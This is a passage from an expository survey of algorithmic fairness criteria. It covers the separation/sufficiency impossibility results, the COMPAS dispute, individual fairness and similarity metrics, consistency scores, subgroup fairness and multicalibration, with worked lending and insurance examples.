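Without that overlap, both criteria can hold. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome is the exact sequence of three coin tosses. The coin lands heads half the time for one group and a quarter of the time for the other, and the predictor reports only the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, whatever the group. Sufficiency holds because, within each group, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally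 likely. The predictor is useful but imperfect, since two heads could mean any of three sequences. A lender that predicts only whether someone will repay cannot satisfy both criteria this way.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results became prominent because of an argument over the court tool COMPAS. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and reports the following results.

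| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| People with a higher-risk label who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| People with a low-risk label who did not reoffend | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica based its charge on the two error rates, which are in the third and fourth rows.

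Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, argued in a published critique that the tool was unbiased because a higher-risk label was about equally predictive for both groups, at 63% and 59%. It called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete, and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

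Two papers soon explained how both sides could be right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, first released in October 2016, showed that the differences in error rates followed directly from using an equally predictive tool on groups with different rates of reoffending. Her formula is equivalent to the one above, with reoffending in place of repayment.

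The formula also shows that most of the gap ProPublica found was unavoidable. Suppose that, in both groups, COMPAS had given a higher-risk label to 72% of reoffenders, and 63% of people with that label had reoffended. COMPAS would still have given the label to 45% of black non-reoffenders and 27% of white ones.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly concludes that white defendants labeled higher risk were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with the same label. Its own table shows that 63% of black defendants labeled higher risk reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. The conclusion rests on likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders labeled higher risk by the share of non-reoffenders labeled higher risk. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. To get the odds of reoffending among defendants labeled higher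 risk, the ratio has to be multiplied by the group's overall odds of reoffending, which were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. The products are about 1.70 and 1.45, which correspond to the 63% and 59% in the table.

ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after it adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. This analysis is close to another test of separation because it compares people with the same outcome, and a calibrated score could fail it too.

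#### The result for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. Calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with the good outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people with the bad outcome can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

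The proof is short. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so in the lending example

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6 and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If repayers averaged 0.8, defaulters would have to average 0.30 in group a and about 0.09 in group b.

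This proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over the others. They call calibration crucial for a risk tool but think it may still be important to know that the tool fails the other two. Corbett-Davies and Goel see the theorems mainly as conflicts between "problematic" criteria rather than fundamental limits on fair machine learning. Even someone who rejects separation as a requirement still has to explain to defendants why innocent members of one group face more false alarms. The theorem explains why a calibrated tool produces that pattern, but it does not justify detaining anyone based on the tool's scores.

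#### An error in the data

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data processing mistake by ProPublica had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the predictive values, so the figures of 63% and 59% are unreliable estimates of how often people with a higher-risk label reoffended. It had little effect on the error rates, which were the basis of ProPublica's complaint.

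### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

The theorems apply sufficiency and separation to the same output. *Classification* points out that a score can therefore satisfy sufficiency while the decisions based on it satisfy separation, without contradicting the theorems. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when this is possible with one cut-off for everyone. A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score exactly when, in every group, the positive predictive value is at least the cut-off and the negative predictive value is more than one minus the cut-off.

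The decisions in the lending example already satisfy separation. Their lowest positive predictive value is 63.2% and their lowest negative predictive value is 72.7%, so the cut-off can be anything above 27.3% and up to 63.2%. With a cut-off of 50%, for instance, the following scores would work.

| | Score in group a | Score in group b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved applicants | 0.857 | 0.632 |
| Refused applicants | 0.273 | 0.097 |

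Each score equals the repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated by group. Applying the cut-off to them reproduces the original decisions. With a cut-off of 75%, no calibrated score could produce these decisions, because only 63.2% of the people approved in group b repay.

These scores are crude, since they take only two values in each group. Reich and Vijaykumar look for the most accurate scores that meet both conditions. On COMPAS, with a cut-off of 0.54, their method eliminated the racial gap in error rates while preserving calibration, although it changes some scores at random. The predictive values of the decisions still have to differ between groups.

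### How close the criteria can come

The theorems so far concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three of their conditions nearly hold, then either base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound that is easier to apply. For a score that is calibrated in both groups, it becomes

(difference in base rates) × (average error) ≤ average gap in scores.

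The average error is the average distance between the score and the outcome (0 or 1) in either group. The average gap combines the difference between the groups' repayers with the difference between their defaulters. With base rates 30 points apart and an average error of 0.3, the gap must be at least 0.09. With the same average error and base rates only 5 points apart, the gap could be as small as 0.015, which an auditor might reasonably ignore.

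In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that there are many more ways to satisfy the criteria approximately than people assume. They varied each rate in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations in which two groups had similar false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values. When they allowed differences of up to 5 points, they found many such combinations for groups whose base rates were less than 20 points apart. They describe base-rate differences of 10 to 15 points as common.

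They then checked tasks from five real datasets to see whether it was possible to select a given number of people while keeping all three measures similar across groups and without reducing the positive predictive value. For employment in New York, this was possible for both sex and race at every selection size they tried. For diabetes risk, where the base rates of women and men differed by 45 points, it was possible only when they selected 5% to 10% of people. For results on a Ukrainian language test, it was never possible by sex, although the base rates were only 6 points apart, at 4% and 11%.

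This experiment shows that suitable selections exist, but not that a model could find them. Bell and colleagues chose people using their known outcomes, whereas a lender has only their features.

The tolerance Bell and colleagues allow can also hide large differences. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers in both groups, along with 6% of defaulters in group a and 2% in group b. The positive predictive values are 95.2% and 94.5%, so the groups are within 5 points of each other on all three measures. But a defaulter in group a is three times as likely to get a loan as one in group b. The negative predictive values, which Bell and colleagues do not include, are 76% and 92%, so the lender is far from sufficiency even though it is close to separation and predictive parity.

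In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022), Hsu, Nandy and colleagues adjust a trained model's outputs to reduce violations of equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal predictive values at the same time. In their experiments, violations of all three fell with little loss of performance, although some remained.

#### Trading separation for sufficiency

Benger and Ligett study the whole range of compromises between separation and sufficiency. They measure deviation from separation by how much can be inferred about group membership from the score among people with the same outcome, and deviation from sufficiency by how much can be inferred about it from the outcome among people with the same score. Each deviation is zero when its criterion holds exactly.

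If they use mutual information as the measure, written I, the two deviations obey a simple equation:

deviation from sufficiency = deviation from separation + I(A; Y) − I(A; R).

In the lending example, with the decision in place of the score, the deviation from separation is zero. Group membership shares 0.067 bits of information with repayment and 0.024 bits with approval, and the difference, 0.043 bits, is the deviation from sufficiency. By the same equation, if the score is independent of group membership, I(A; R) is zero and the deviation from sufficiency must be at least I(A; Y).

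Benger and Ligett plot the smallest possible deviation from sufficiency for each level of deviation from separation. When the features contain everything that group membership could reveal about the outcome, the curve slopes downward, flattens out and reaches zero. Because of this shape, a lender that starts from full sufficiency may give up a little of it for a relatively large improvement in separation. But if the features reveal less about group membership than the outcome does, no score based on them can satisfy sufficiency. This can happen when a developer removes the protected attribute from the data, hoping to make the model fairer.

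The curve describes what is possible when the full distribution of the data is known, and Benger and Ligett leave open how to compute the best predictors efficiently. Their measures are also averages, so a large deviation in a small group may have little effect on them. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers an algorithm for one part of the problem. Given calibrated scores, it finds the yes-or-no decisions that deviate least from separation while satisfying sufficiency. In practice, these decisions were often about as accurate as the most accurate ones that satisfy sufficiency.

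## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead of group averages. Its best-known definition, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that people who are similar for a particular task have similar chances of each decision. Philosophers and lawyers have long held that one should treat like cases alike. The paper put this principle in mathematical form, which depends on someone first measuring how similar two people are.

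### The definition

The similarity metric, written d, gives the distance between two people for the task at hand. It runs from 0, for people who do not differ in any relevant way, to about 1, for people who are very dissimilar. A classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over the possible decisions, such as an 80% chance of approval and a 20% chance of refusal. For every pair of people i and j, the definition requires

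D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j),

where D measures the distance between their two distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With a standard choice of D and a yes-or-no decision, it becomes

|p(i) − p(j)| ≤ d(i, j),

where p is the probability of approval. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a wealthier family, which the metric ignores, so the distance between them is only 0.01. If an algorithm gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the gap is twenty times what the condition allows.

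A gap in probabilities can look small when the decision is rare. If one person has a 1% chance of a loan and another has a 5% chance, the gap is 4 percentage points, but the second person is five times as likely to get the loan. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer a version based on ratios, in which neither person's chance of any decision may exceed e^d times the other's, where d is the distance between them. At a distance of 0.1, one person's chance can be at most about 1.105 times the other's.

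### Why the decisions have to be random

A rule that gives everyone a definite yes or no can rarely meet this condition. Its approval probabilities are all 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must receive the same decision. For example, suppose there are 101 loan applicants, one at each credit rating from 0 to 100, and each rating point adds 0.01 to the distance. Each applicant must get the same decision as the one rated a point lower, so the lender must approve everyone or refuse everyone. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, note that the same is true whenever applicants vary continuously.

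The lender can solve this problem by using a lottery. If it approves an applicant rated 70 with a probability of 70%, one rated 71 with 71%, and so on, each rating point changes the chance of approval by exactly the amount the metric allows.

The drawback is that two applicants with the same rating have the same chance of a loan, but luck may give it to one and not the other. Ordinary cut-offs also become hard to defend, because a lender with a cut-off of 75% makes opposite decisions about applicants at 74% and 75%. Fleisher cites a similar objection by Johnson and Jordan, who point out that a principle of this kind would forbid a minimum driving age.

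### Finding the best rule

Many rules satisfy the condition, so Dwork and colleagues let the decision maker choose the one that serves its interests best. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla apply for a loan. The lender expects to gain $300 by approving Ana and to lose $100 by approving either of the others. Ana and Ben are 0.2 apart, Ben and Carla are 0.3 apart, and Ana and Carla are 0.5 apart. The lender looks for the approval probabilities a, b and c that maximise

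300a − 100b − 100c

subject to |a − b| ≤ 0.2, |b − c| ≤ 0.3 and |a − c| ≤ 0.5.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carla | Expected gain | Meets the condition? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Approve only Ana | 100% | 0% | 0% | $300 | No |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | $100 | Yes |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 | Yes |
| Best permitted rule | 100% | 80% | 50% | $170 | Yes |

No permitted rule can have an expected gain above $170. Ben's chance must be at least a − 0.2 and Carla's at least a − 0.5. The expected gain is therefore at most 300a − 100(a − 0.2) − 100(a − 0.5) = 100a + 70, which cannot exceed 170. Without a lottery, the lender could earn at most $100.

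The condition can also hurt an applicant the lender wants. If approving Carla would cost $400 instead of $100, the best permitted rule would give Ana a 50% chance, Ben 30% and Carla none. Ana loses half her chance because someone moderately similar to her is a bad risk.

This is a linear programme, meaning that its goal and constraints are all linear, and computers can solve such problems efficiently. But the number of constraints grows quickly. With 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 pairs and two inequalities for each. The solution also covers only the people in the calculation, while a lender needs a rule for future applicants. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), no method that learns from a sample can guarantee the condition for every pair in the population.

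Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, because they do not trust the decision maker to choose it. They also want the metric to be public and open to revision. A lender's preferences affect only the quantity it maximises, so two lenders could share a metric and still behave differently, for instance if one wanted customers with good credit and the other customers with poor credit.

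### What group averages miss

Several practices that satisfy group criteria violate this definition. One is hiring equal shares of two groups but selecting carefully in only one, as the company described earlier does. If equally qualified people are identical under the metric, any difference in their chances of being hired violates the condition.

The redlining bank with calibrated scores also fails this condition if the metric compares applicants by their own finances, because the bank treats equally creditworthy people differently depending on where they live. If the metric counted neighbourhood as a relevant difference, the bank could pass.

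Dwork and colleagues also describe "reverse tokenism". A bank accused of refusing a loan because of race might point to a better-qualified white applicant whom it also refused. By refusing one good customer, it could answer every such complaint. The individual fairness condition prevents this because the bank would have to treat that applicant like everyone similar to them.

The word "awareness" in the title means that the metric may take the protected attribute into account. Suppose the most talented students in one group usually study engineering, while those in a second group usually study finance. An employer that ignores group membership and recruits only finance graduates may hire equal shares of both groups but miss the best candidates in the first. A metric that accounts for this difference could rate a top engineering student from the first group as similar to a top finance student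 from the second.

Individual fairness also gives people grounds for complaint. Ben-David and colleagues point out that two people are enough to prove a violation, as when a rejected student finds that the university admitted a friend with lower grades. Two people can't prove a violation of a group criterion, because adding or removing a single person can change whether approval rates are equal. However, individual fairness does not identify which of the two the decision maker wronged. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a useful criterion should, because a plaintiff in court has to show harm.

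### Equal treatment can be equally bad

Fleisher's simplest objection is that similar treatment does not guarantee fair treatment. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet students who could have succeeded there can reasonably complain. In another example, the makers of a court tool raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. This leaves every defendant worse off but does not change the differences between their scores.

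One reply is that these policies are wrong but not unfair. Fleisher finds this unconvincing, since fairness usually includes being able to justify a decision to the person affected. The reply would also make the criterion less useful, because the criterion would allow plainly wrong decisions. Dwork and colleagues can answer that a decision maker rarely wants to reject everyone, and in the lending example doing so would give up $170. That answer helps only when the lender's interests happen to match the applicants'.

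Even a sincere attempt to treat similar people similarly can make people worse off. Suppose a lender approves one of 100 nearly identical applicants. The other 99 have a valid complaint, but the lender's easiest way to satisfy the condition is to reject the one it approved. Ben-David and colleagues use an example like this to show that a change can remove every violation without helping anyone.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, adds that the definition never requires treating different people differently. If one defendant is much less likely to reoffend than another, the definition still allows a tool to give them the same score. Eva suggests that it is just as plausible to require treatment to differ at least as much as people do. Combining both requirements would mean that treatment must differ exactly as much as people do, which would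 rule out rejecting everyone unless all the applicants were alike.

*Accurate Fairness* (Li, Wu and Su, 2022) instead compares a person with hypothetical counterparts who have the same features but a different protected attribute, and requires the predictions for all of them to match the person's actual outcome. If a woman repaid her loan, the model should predict repayment both for her and for an otherwise identical man. A lender that refuses everyone fails this test if any of them would have repaid. But the test relies on recorded outcomes, which may be biased, and it no longer requires similar predictions for two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar. It also changes only the recorded attribute, whereas counterfactual fairness also accounts for the attribute's effects on other features.

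### Who counts as similar

Choosing a metric requires a moral judgement, which Fleisher illustrates with two universities. The first trains its admissions model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success well, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Its metric might treat a white applicant who scored 1400 as similar to a black applicant who scored 1250.

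Each university can construct a metric under which its model treats similar people similarly. Preferring the second metric requires a view about when it is fair to consider race, which the principle of similar treatment does not supply. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because applying it requires a prior judgement about what is fair.

Fleisher acknowledges that a metric could still be useful for collecting moral judgements. Once people have agreed on whom to treat alike, they can use the condition to find cases where a model departs from that agreement. This seems a good defence of the criterion as a test. Dwork and colleagues never intended the metric to be free of moral judgement, and they describe it as society's best available approximation to the truth. Publishing the metric also lets people challenge assumptions that would otherwise remain hidden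 in a lender's model.

Dwork and colleagues mention credit scores as a possible metric and suggest that machine learning could partly automate the construction of one. Eva objects that if a second model decides which features matter, the fairness of the first model depends on the fairness of the second. Checking the second model with the same criterion would require another metric. Equally accurate models can also rely on different features. If one relies on income and another on payment history, an applicant with a low income and a perfect payment record will count as similar to different people under each model.

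Ben-David and colleagues complain that practitioners often adopt a convenient metric without arguing that it suits the task. Some practitioners measure similarity using the model's own internal calculations, so the justification for the model's decisions depends partly on the model itself. The right metric also need not be a simple function of what the lender has recorded, so the features may lack the necessary information. These difficulties help explain why practitioners use individual fairness less than group fairness, as Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) report in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*.

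#### Values that do not fit on one scale

Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no accurate metric exists. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on a test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee agrees that her application has improved but still cannot decide, which seems reasonable.

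Suppose a metric measures how far each applicant is from an ideal student. If being undecided between two applicants means they are equally far from the ideal, Bridget must be as far from it as Claire was before the second test and also as far as Claire is after it. But Claire's improvement must have brought her closer, so no set of numbers can satisfy all three requirements. Philosophers call values like these incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure.

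Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking of how similar people are, which could leave some comparisons unsettled. But a ranking does not show how large the differences are, so it places weaker limits on treatment. Indecision also may not have to mean exactly equal distance, since a committee might accept a rough metric that ignores small differences. The problem is probably less serious for loans, where the lender mainly wants to know who will repay, than for university admissions, where the committee has several goals.

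### Learning similarity from people

Dwork and colleagues considered asking a panel of experts to judge how similar pairs of people are. Experts are expensive and could judge only a small share of the pairs, so an algorithm would have to estimate the rest. Dwork and colleagues also suggested using machine learning to compare people within a group, and human knowledge to compare people across groups.

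Fleisher describes how Ilvento builds a similarity metric from human judgements about whether people are relevantly similar, while Mukherjee and colleagues learn one from human feedback or from hand-picked groups of similar examples. These methods assume that people can recognise unfairness even if they cannot express it in a formula. Ben-David and colleagues doubt that such feedback is precise enough, because people find it hard to put a number on similarity. The methods also often require researchers to know the metric's general form in advance.

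*Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* uses judges to identify pairs of people whom a model should treat alike, instead of asking them for numbers. An algorithm then minimises prediction error subject to those constraints. The constraints can come from a panel or a single person, and they do not have to fit any metric. For example, a judge might want equal treatment for Ana and Ben, and for Ben and Carla, but not for Ana and Carla. Under a metric, if the first two pairs are at distance zero, the third must be too. The researchers proved that accuracy and fairness generalise to new cases, and collected some judgements about defendants in the COMPAS data.

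Fleisher worries that biases people share will affect all these methods. Averaging many opinions removes random mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes. If every judge places a black applicant and a white applicant 0.1 further apart than their records justify, the average distance will be 0.1 too high even with 1,000 judges. A lender could then make the black applicant's chance of approval 10 percentage points lower than the records justify and still pass.

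Fleisher concedes that moral philosophers also rely on people's intuitions, but they check those intuitions against principles and theories. Fleisher recommends group criteria as a similar check on a learned metric, because they can reveal a bias that appears only across many decisions. This is sensible, but group criteria can also miss biases, so meeting one would not show that the metric is unbiased.

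#### Criteria without distances

Ben-David and colleagues suggest a criterion that needs no measure of distance between people. If a lender approves several applicants, it should also approve anyone whose features lie between theirs. On a graph of income against savings, three approved applicants form a triangle, and a refused applicant inside it has a valid complaint. With two features, any violation can be shown with at most four people, and it is clear which of them the lender wronged. The criterion makes sense only if each feature consistently raises or consistently lowers the chance of a good outcome.

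Eva proposes returning to group comparisons, using a criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the original lending example, the average scores would have to differ by 30 points. An auditor can check this without a similarity metric, but any score calibrated by group satisfies the criterion, including the redlining bank's. Base rate tracking alone therefore cannot replace comparisons between individuals, though this does not defeat Eva's proposal, which combines it with other group criteria.

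### The consistency score

In practice, auditors often use a simpler measure that compares each person with their nearest neighbours, the people whose recorded features are most similar. AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, calculates it as

consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |Ŷᵢ − average Ŷ of person i's k nearest neighbours|,

where n is the number of people and k is 5 unless the user changes it. If the lender approves someone and three of their five neighbours, the difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The toolkit averages these differences over everyone and subtracts the result from 1, so a score of 1 means perfect consistency.

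*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses neighbours because this greatly reduces the number of comparisons. The 48,842 people in the Adult dataset form about 1.2 billion pairs, but comparing each person with five neighbours takes only about 244,000 comparisons.

Published scores may not all be comparable, because an older version of the AIF360 documentation gives a different formula. It subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions instead of their average. With five neighbours, that formula gives a score of 0.2 to a lender that approves everyone and 1 to a lender that refuses everyone, though both should score 1.

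#### Why it is a weak substitute

A high consistency score shows only that people with similar recorded features get similar decisions. It does not test whether those features are the right ones for comparing people. If address is among them, a redlined applicant's nearest neighbours in the data may all live in the same neighbourhood. The bank will have refused them too, so its decisions would look highly consistent despite the redlining.

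The average can also hide large differences when the score uses probabilities instead of decisions. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of approval and two neighbours have chances of 10% and 90%. The neighbours average 50%, so the applicant's treatment scores as perfectly consistent, even though each neighbour's chance differs from the applicant's by 40 percentage points. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) cites a 2025 warning by Waller and colleagues that averaging may obscure individual unfairness, but keeps the measure because it is simple.

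Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, modify the score to identify individuals who may need a closer look. They compare each person only with others within a fixed distance and give closer neighbours more weight. If every pair within that distance satisfies the condition of Dwork and colleagues, each person's deviation from the local average must be small. A small deviation does not guarantee that every pair satisfies the condition, because neighbours' differences can still cancel out.

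Their version also avoids comparing an unusual applicant with people who are nearest but not very similar. However, someone with no neighbours within the chosen distance receives a perfect score by default. Zhao and Ng therefore recommend reporting how many people have neighbours and giving separate results for those people. They also warn that a person's score depends on who else is in the data, so it can change even if the model's prediction for that person does not.

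Small changes in the features can have the same effect. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, Maity (2026) studied what happens when every person's features shift slightly while the predictions stay fixed. If nobody moves by more than ε, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε. A person's set of neighbours therefore cannot change if the nearest non-neighbour is more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour. For example, if those distances are 1.1 and 1.0, the neighbours stay the same if everyone moves by less than 0.025.

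Maity tested the effect of random shifts on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, using ten neighbours and 30 rounds of shifts for each setting. Neighbours changed much more often in COMPAS than in the other two, and the audit results varied more when more neighbours changed. Replacing one of ten neighbours can alter a person's score by as much as 0.1, so a difference between two audits may reflect a rounding or scaling choice rather than a change in the model. Maity's audit averages the gaps between a person and each neighbour, which at least keeps them from cancelling out.

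### Meritocratic fairness

Researchers also use "individual fairness" for meritocratic fairness, which Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2016. It requires that a decision maker never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one, so it needs a ranking of people instead of a measure of how similar they are. For a loan, the ranking could follow each applicant's true probability of repaying.

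A decision rule can satisfy either criterion while violating the other. Suppose Ana is better qualified than Ben, and Ben is better qualified than Carla. Approving only Ana satisfies meritocratic fairness but violates the similarity condition, because Ben is only 0.2 away from her. Giving Ana a 50% chance, Ben 60% and Carla 50% satisfies the similarity condition but violates meritocratic fairness, because Ben has a better chance than Ana.

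Meritocratic fairness therefore allows an ordinary cut-off and identifies the better-qualified person as the one with a complaint. But it is difficult to establish who is better qualified. Ben-David and colleagues note that the criterion, unlike the similarity condition, usually depends on outcomes, and a lender never observes the outcomes of people it refused. Fleisher adds that past oppression affects who acquires qualifications, so a rule that rewards merit may reproduce the inequalities that fairness research aims to reduce.

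## Criteria for subgroups and criteria based on causes

Some criteria don't fit neatly into either the group or the individual category. Subgroup fairness compares group statistics, but across so many overlapping groups that it comes close to protecting individuals. Causal criteria depend on how group membership affects people's lives and the decisions about them, and can apply to one person or a whole population.

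### Fairness for combinations of attributes

A lender can approve men and women at equal rates, and black and white applicants at equal rates, while refusing every black woman. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four equally large groups, in which a classifier approves only black men and white women.

| Approval rate | Black | White | All |
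|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Independence holds for sex alone and for race alone, but fails as badly as possible for combinations of the two. If half the people in each combined group would repay, the same is true of equal opportunity.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 of them. Nor can an auditor ask for equality across every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that fairly simple rules about protected attributes can pick out, such as "black women over 60". For approval rates, they require of every such group that

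(group's share of the population) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a chosen limit. Each cell in the table scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by the group's share stops the auditor from reacting to gaps in groups too small to measure reliably, but it also weakens the protection of small minorities. If a lender approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the result is only 0.005.

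#### The cost of an audit

Finding a badly treated group amounts to a prediction problem. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants. If a rule about protected attributes predicts the model's decisions better than a coin toss, then the people who fit the rule, or those who don't, have an unusual approval rate. In the table, the rule "black man or white woman" predicts every decision.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts better than guessing when the best available rule may still make errors. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always do this, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary methods such as logistic regression often succeed, so an auditor can use one to predict a model's decisions from protected attributes. But an unfair group may exist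 even if the method doesn't find one.

The same search can help train a fairer model. An "Auditor" algorithm searches for the group with the largest violation, and a "Learner" algorithm retrains with a penalty for it. After many rounds, the final model is a random mixture of the Learner's models. Kearns and colleagues tried this on 1,994 American communities, predicting which 30% had the most violent crime. They defined groups using 18 attributes, mostly racial statistics, and aimed to equalize the groups' rates of false alarms among low-crime communities.

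Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The trained models ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a false alarm rate 25 percentage points from the average in a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data. The researchers measured error and unfairness on the training data, so the experiment does not show how fair the models would be on new communities.

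Methods that target one attribute at a time may not ensure fairness for combinations of attributes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which common methods often met their constraints for single attributes but left substantial violations for combinations.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to calibration. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a large class. The groups can overlap and can be defined using any recorded features, not only protected attributes.

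This would expose the redlining bank that gave everyone in a neighbourhood a score of 70%. Suppose half the residents have high incomes and a 95% chance of repaying, and the other half have low incomes and a 45% chance. If the class includes the group of high-income residents in the neighbourhood, the bank's score fails, because 95% of them repay.

An algorithm can produce a multicalibrated score by making one kind of correction repeatedly:

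1. Start with an existing score, or with 0.5 for everyone.
2. Find a sufficiently large set of people who belong to the same group and have about the same score, but whose repayment rate differs from that score by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift their scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such set remains.

In the redlined neighbourhood, the algorithm might first raise the high-income residents' scores from 0.70 to 0.95. Everyone who still scores 0.70 has a low income, and only 45% of them repay, so when the algorithm next checks the whole neighbourhood, it lowers their scores to 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.75, the bank would now approve the high-income residents it had wrongly refused.

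A correction for one group can upset the calibration of another that overlaps with it, so the algorithm has to keep rechecking. It eventually stops because each correction reduces the total squared distance between the scores and people's true chances of repaying by at least a minimum amount, and that distance cannot fall below zero.

The limit on the number of corrections does not depend on how many groups there are, but the time needed to find the corrections can. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a general shortcut would have to solve the same hard learning problem as an audit for subgroup fairness. Reusing the data for each check may also cause the algorithm to fit accidents in the sample, because each correction changes who has which score and later checks therefore depend on earlier results. To limit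 this, the researchers reveal a group's repayment rate to the algorithm only when the algorithm's current estimate is clearly wrong, and add random noise to the process.

Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. Applying it to an existing model raises the average squared error by less than six times the tolerance, and any large change to the scores is an improvement. It does not equalize error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that equalizing them is sometimes wrong. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equalizing error rates could understate their risk, while multicalibration requires accurate estimates for them and for everyone else.

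Multicalibration's guarantee covers only subgroups that can be identified from the recorded features. If the bank never records income, no rule can pick out the high-income residents, and a score of 0.70 for everyone passes. It also takes the data as given, so it cannot correct for salaries that are low because of past discrimination.

### Leaving out the protected attribute

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a model may not use the protected attribute, but even a few other features can reveal that attribute almost completely. Suppose groups a and b are equally large, and 80% of group b but only 20% of group a live in a certain district. An applicant from that district has an 80% chance of belonging to group b. If the same percentages of each group attended a certain school, and attendance is unrelated to address within each group, an applicant with both features has a 94% chance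 of belonging to group b. A third feature of this kind would raise the chance to 98%.

Removing the protected attribute can even create a disparity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, so they pay more even though they are no more aggressive than anyone else.

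For example, suppose each of two groups has 1,000 drivers, of whom 200 are aggressive and drive red cars. In group b, 300 calm drivers also have red cars. Aggressive drivers own 400 of the 700 red cars, so an insurer that ignores race estimates a 57% chance that any red car's driver is aggressive. Its average estimate is 11% for group a and 29% for group b, although the true figure is 20% for both. An insurer that used race would estimate 100% for red cars in group a and 40% in group b, and its average for each group would be correct.

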